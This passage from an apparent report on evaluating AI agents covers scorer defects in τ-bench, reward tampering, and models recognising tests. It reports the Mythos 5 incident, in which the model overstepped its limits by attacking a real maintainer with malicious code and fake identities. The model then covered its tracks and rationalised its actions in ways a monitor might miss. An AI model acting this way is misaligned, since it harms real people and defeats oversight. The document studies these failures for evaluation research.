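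This defect does not affect the benchmark's own first score, because the scorer fingerprints the agent's database before the reset. But Chen's separate harness scored each run again after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the scorer compared the reference solution with itself. Others had already reported the missing restoration, and Chen measured its effect on the results.

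The data came from 4,320 runs, in which four agents attempted 30 retail tasks with six simulated customers, two languages and three repetitions. Chen repeated the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database and scored the outcome:

| Agent | Recorded success | Success after replay | Failed runs recorded as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 91% |
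| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 70% |
| **All** | **94.3%** | **65.5%** | **83%** |

There is good evidence that the replay was faithful. All 33,402 tool responses matched the recorded ones exactly. The database results also matched exactly for 137 runs that had hit the step limit, which the defect could not have affected.

The last column, calculated from the other two, explains why the ranking changed. If a scorer passes a share $f$ of failed runs and never fails a successful one, the measured success rate is

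$$J + f(1 - J).$$

If $f$ were the same for every agent, the ranking would stay the same, but the differences between scores would be multiplied by $1-f$. At $f = 0.83$, a real lead of 10 points would be recorded as 1.7. Here $f$ varied between agents, and correcting for it moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third. Its recorded lead of 0.3 points was not statistically significant. After the correction, it was 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 15.6. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max are too close to separate.

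4,320 runs were plenty to estimate 94.3% precisely, and nothing in that figure would have revealed the fault. Chen's method is to test the scorer itself, with eight checks:

| What the auditor does | What a sound scorer should do |
|---|---|
| Scores a run | Leave the environment unchanged |
| Scores it twice | Give the same verdict and leave the same state |
| Scores runs in a different order | Give the same verdicts |
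| Causes an error during scoring | Restore the state and report the error |
| Ends the session | Keep the agent's final state and add no actions to the record |
| Submits a run that does nothing, or only states the right answers | Fail it |
| Submits the reference solution | Pass it |
| Submits an accepted alternative spelling of an answer | Pass it |

Chen tested these checks on 21 deliberately faulty versions of the scorer, using τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and an artificial domain. The faulty scorer behaved measurably differently from the sound one in 57 of the 63 combinations of fault and domain, and the checks caught 54 of those. All three misses were the same fault, a scorer that hides its own errors. A simpler set built from the same checks caught 20 fewer. Chen designed the faults, so these counts don't predict how many unknown faults the checks would find.

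They also missed a real weakness in τ-bench, which accepts a wrong number if it contains the right one, such as 100 when the answer is 10. The corrected 65.5% may therefore still be slightly too high. The method didn't transfer to a second benchmark, AppWorld, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state there.

The same routine can corrupt the trajectory. Chen cites a report that 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in a public archive had the reference solution's actions added at the end. In 58 of them, the record showed the complete solution although the agent hadn't called any tools. Anyone who used those records to study how agents solve the tasks would have attributed the reference solution's actions to the agent.

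### When the agent can change the score directly

In τ-bench, the scorer altered the data it was about to read. An agent can also alter the data a scorer reads, even by accident. If the laptop agent frees space by clearing a folder that contains the evaluator's log, a safety cost computed from that log will be too low.

Let $z$ be the part of the world that the task is about, and let $x$ be the scoring program with its settings and records. The measured score $s(z, x)$ depends on both, but the evaluator wants to know what the agent did to $z$. If the agent's actions can also change $x$, the score may rise while $z$ stays the same or gets worse.

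Ring and Orseau studied an extreme case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), in which an ideal agent has a device that lets it choose its own observations, including its reward. They argued that an agent designed to maximise reward would use the device, while one designed to gain knowledge would not. Everitt and colleagues developed the theory in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), distinguishing tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with its inputs.

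These arguments concern agents that plan perfectly to maximise a signal, so we can't use them to estimate how often a particular language model tampers with its score. But the measurement problem doesn't depend on the agent's motives. If an agent can alter its scorer, a high score could come from good work or from tampering, and we can't tell which from the scores alone, however many runs we do.

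The scoring program, reference answers and logs therefore have to be on a system the agent can't access, and the environment, not the agent, should record the agent's actions. Shutting down the agent's container before scoring, as AppSci-Bench does, protects the scoring program but doesn't restore records the agent has already changed. Measurements of harm need the same protection, since protecting only the success score could still leave the evaluator with a false record of harm.

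A language model that scores an agent by reading its trajectory can't be completely separated from the agent, because the agent wrote much of that trajectory. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's own incidents, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the actions of its model Mythos 5 because the model's faulty reasoning made them seem justified. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having a second judge assess the actions and their effects without seeing the agent's explanations.

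### When the agent recognises a test

An agent may also behave differently because something it observes suggests that it is being tested. It may do things it would otherwise avoid if it concludes that nothing around it is real, and the test then overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because an agent that thinks someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual.

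The first possibility came up in an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a difficult hacking challenge in a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, the institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs.

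In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute discovered the incident through its own network monitoring records, which the agent hadn't altered.

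In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident from just before the malicious submission. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, as happens routinely in long runs, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Another program simulated all the responses, so nothing reached the internet.

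Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. A section explicitly telling it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 replays.

So a mistaken belief that the target was simulated can't fully explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, the model took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Five other models also often attacked in situations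 where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider varied enormously:

| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
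| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, so their better results may not mean that Anthropic fixed the problem. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite difficulty, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were made up, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their analysis of the replays.

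Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $q$ of runs, and let $v_1$ and $v_0$ be its violation rates when it does and doesn't. The measured rate is

$$v = q\,v_1 + (1-q)\,v_0.$$

A measured rate of 1% could come from a model that breaks the rules in 1% of all runs. It could also come from a model that recognises the test 95% of the time, follows the rules whenever it does, and breaks them in 20% of the remaining runs. In real use, the second model could break the rules 20 times as often as the first.

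Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is only a partial answer. The model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways. Mythos 5 mentioned a test of its conduct in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards, it identified such a test in 45% of runs, though the question may have prompted the idea.

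An experiment on the model's internal workings gives stronger evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in 2025, reports that the model recognised many alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations associated with that recognition, the model behaved worse in some cases, so recognising the tests probably improved some of its results.

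None of these rates estimates how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use. The replays began when Mythos 5 was already about to attack, and the new scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts. In the original test, the safeguards were off, nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders, and a faulty prompt in some runs suggested that no permitted solution existed. Some agents also used accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind, so the 43 runs weren't fully independent.

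The incident does show that such an attack can happen outside a simulation, because the maintainer and the project were real. It also weakens the excuse that a model misbehaved only because it thought it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said nothing was real.

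Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the agent may have recognised the test. At 95% confidence, 300 runs without a violation normally rule out a violation rate above about 1%. But if the agent recognised the test in 270 of them and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test, and they rule out only rates above about 10%.
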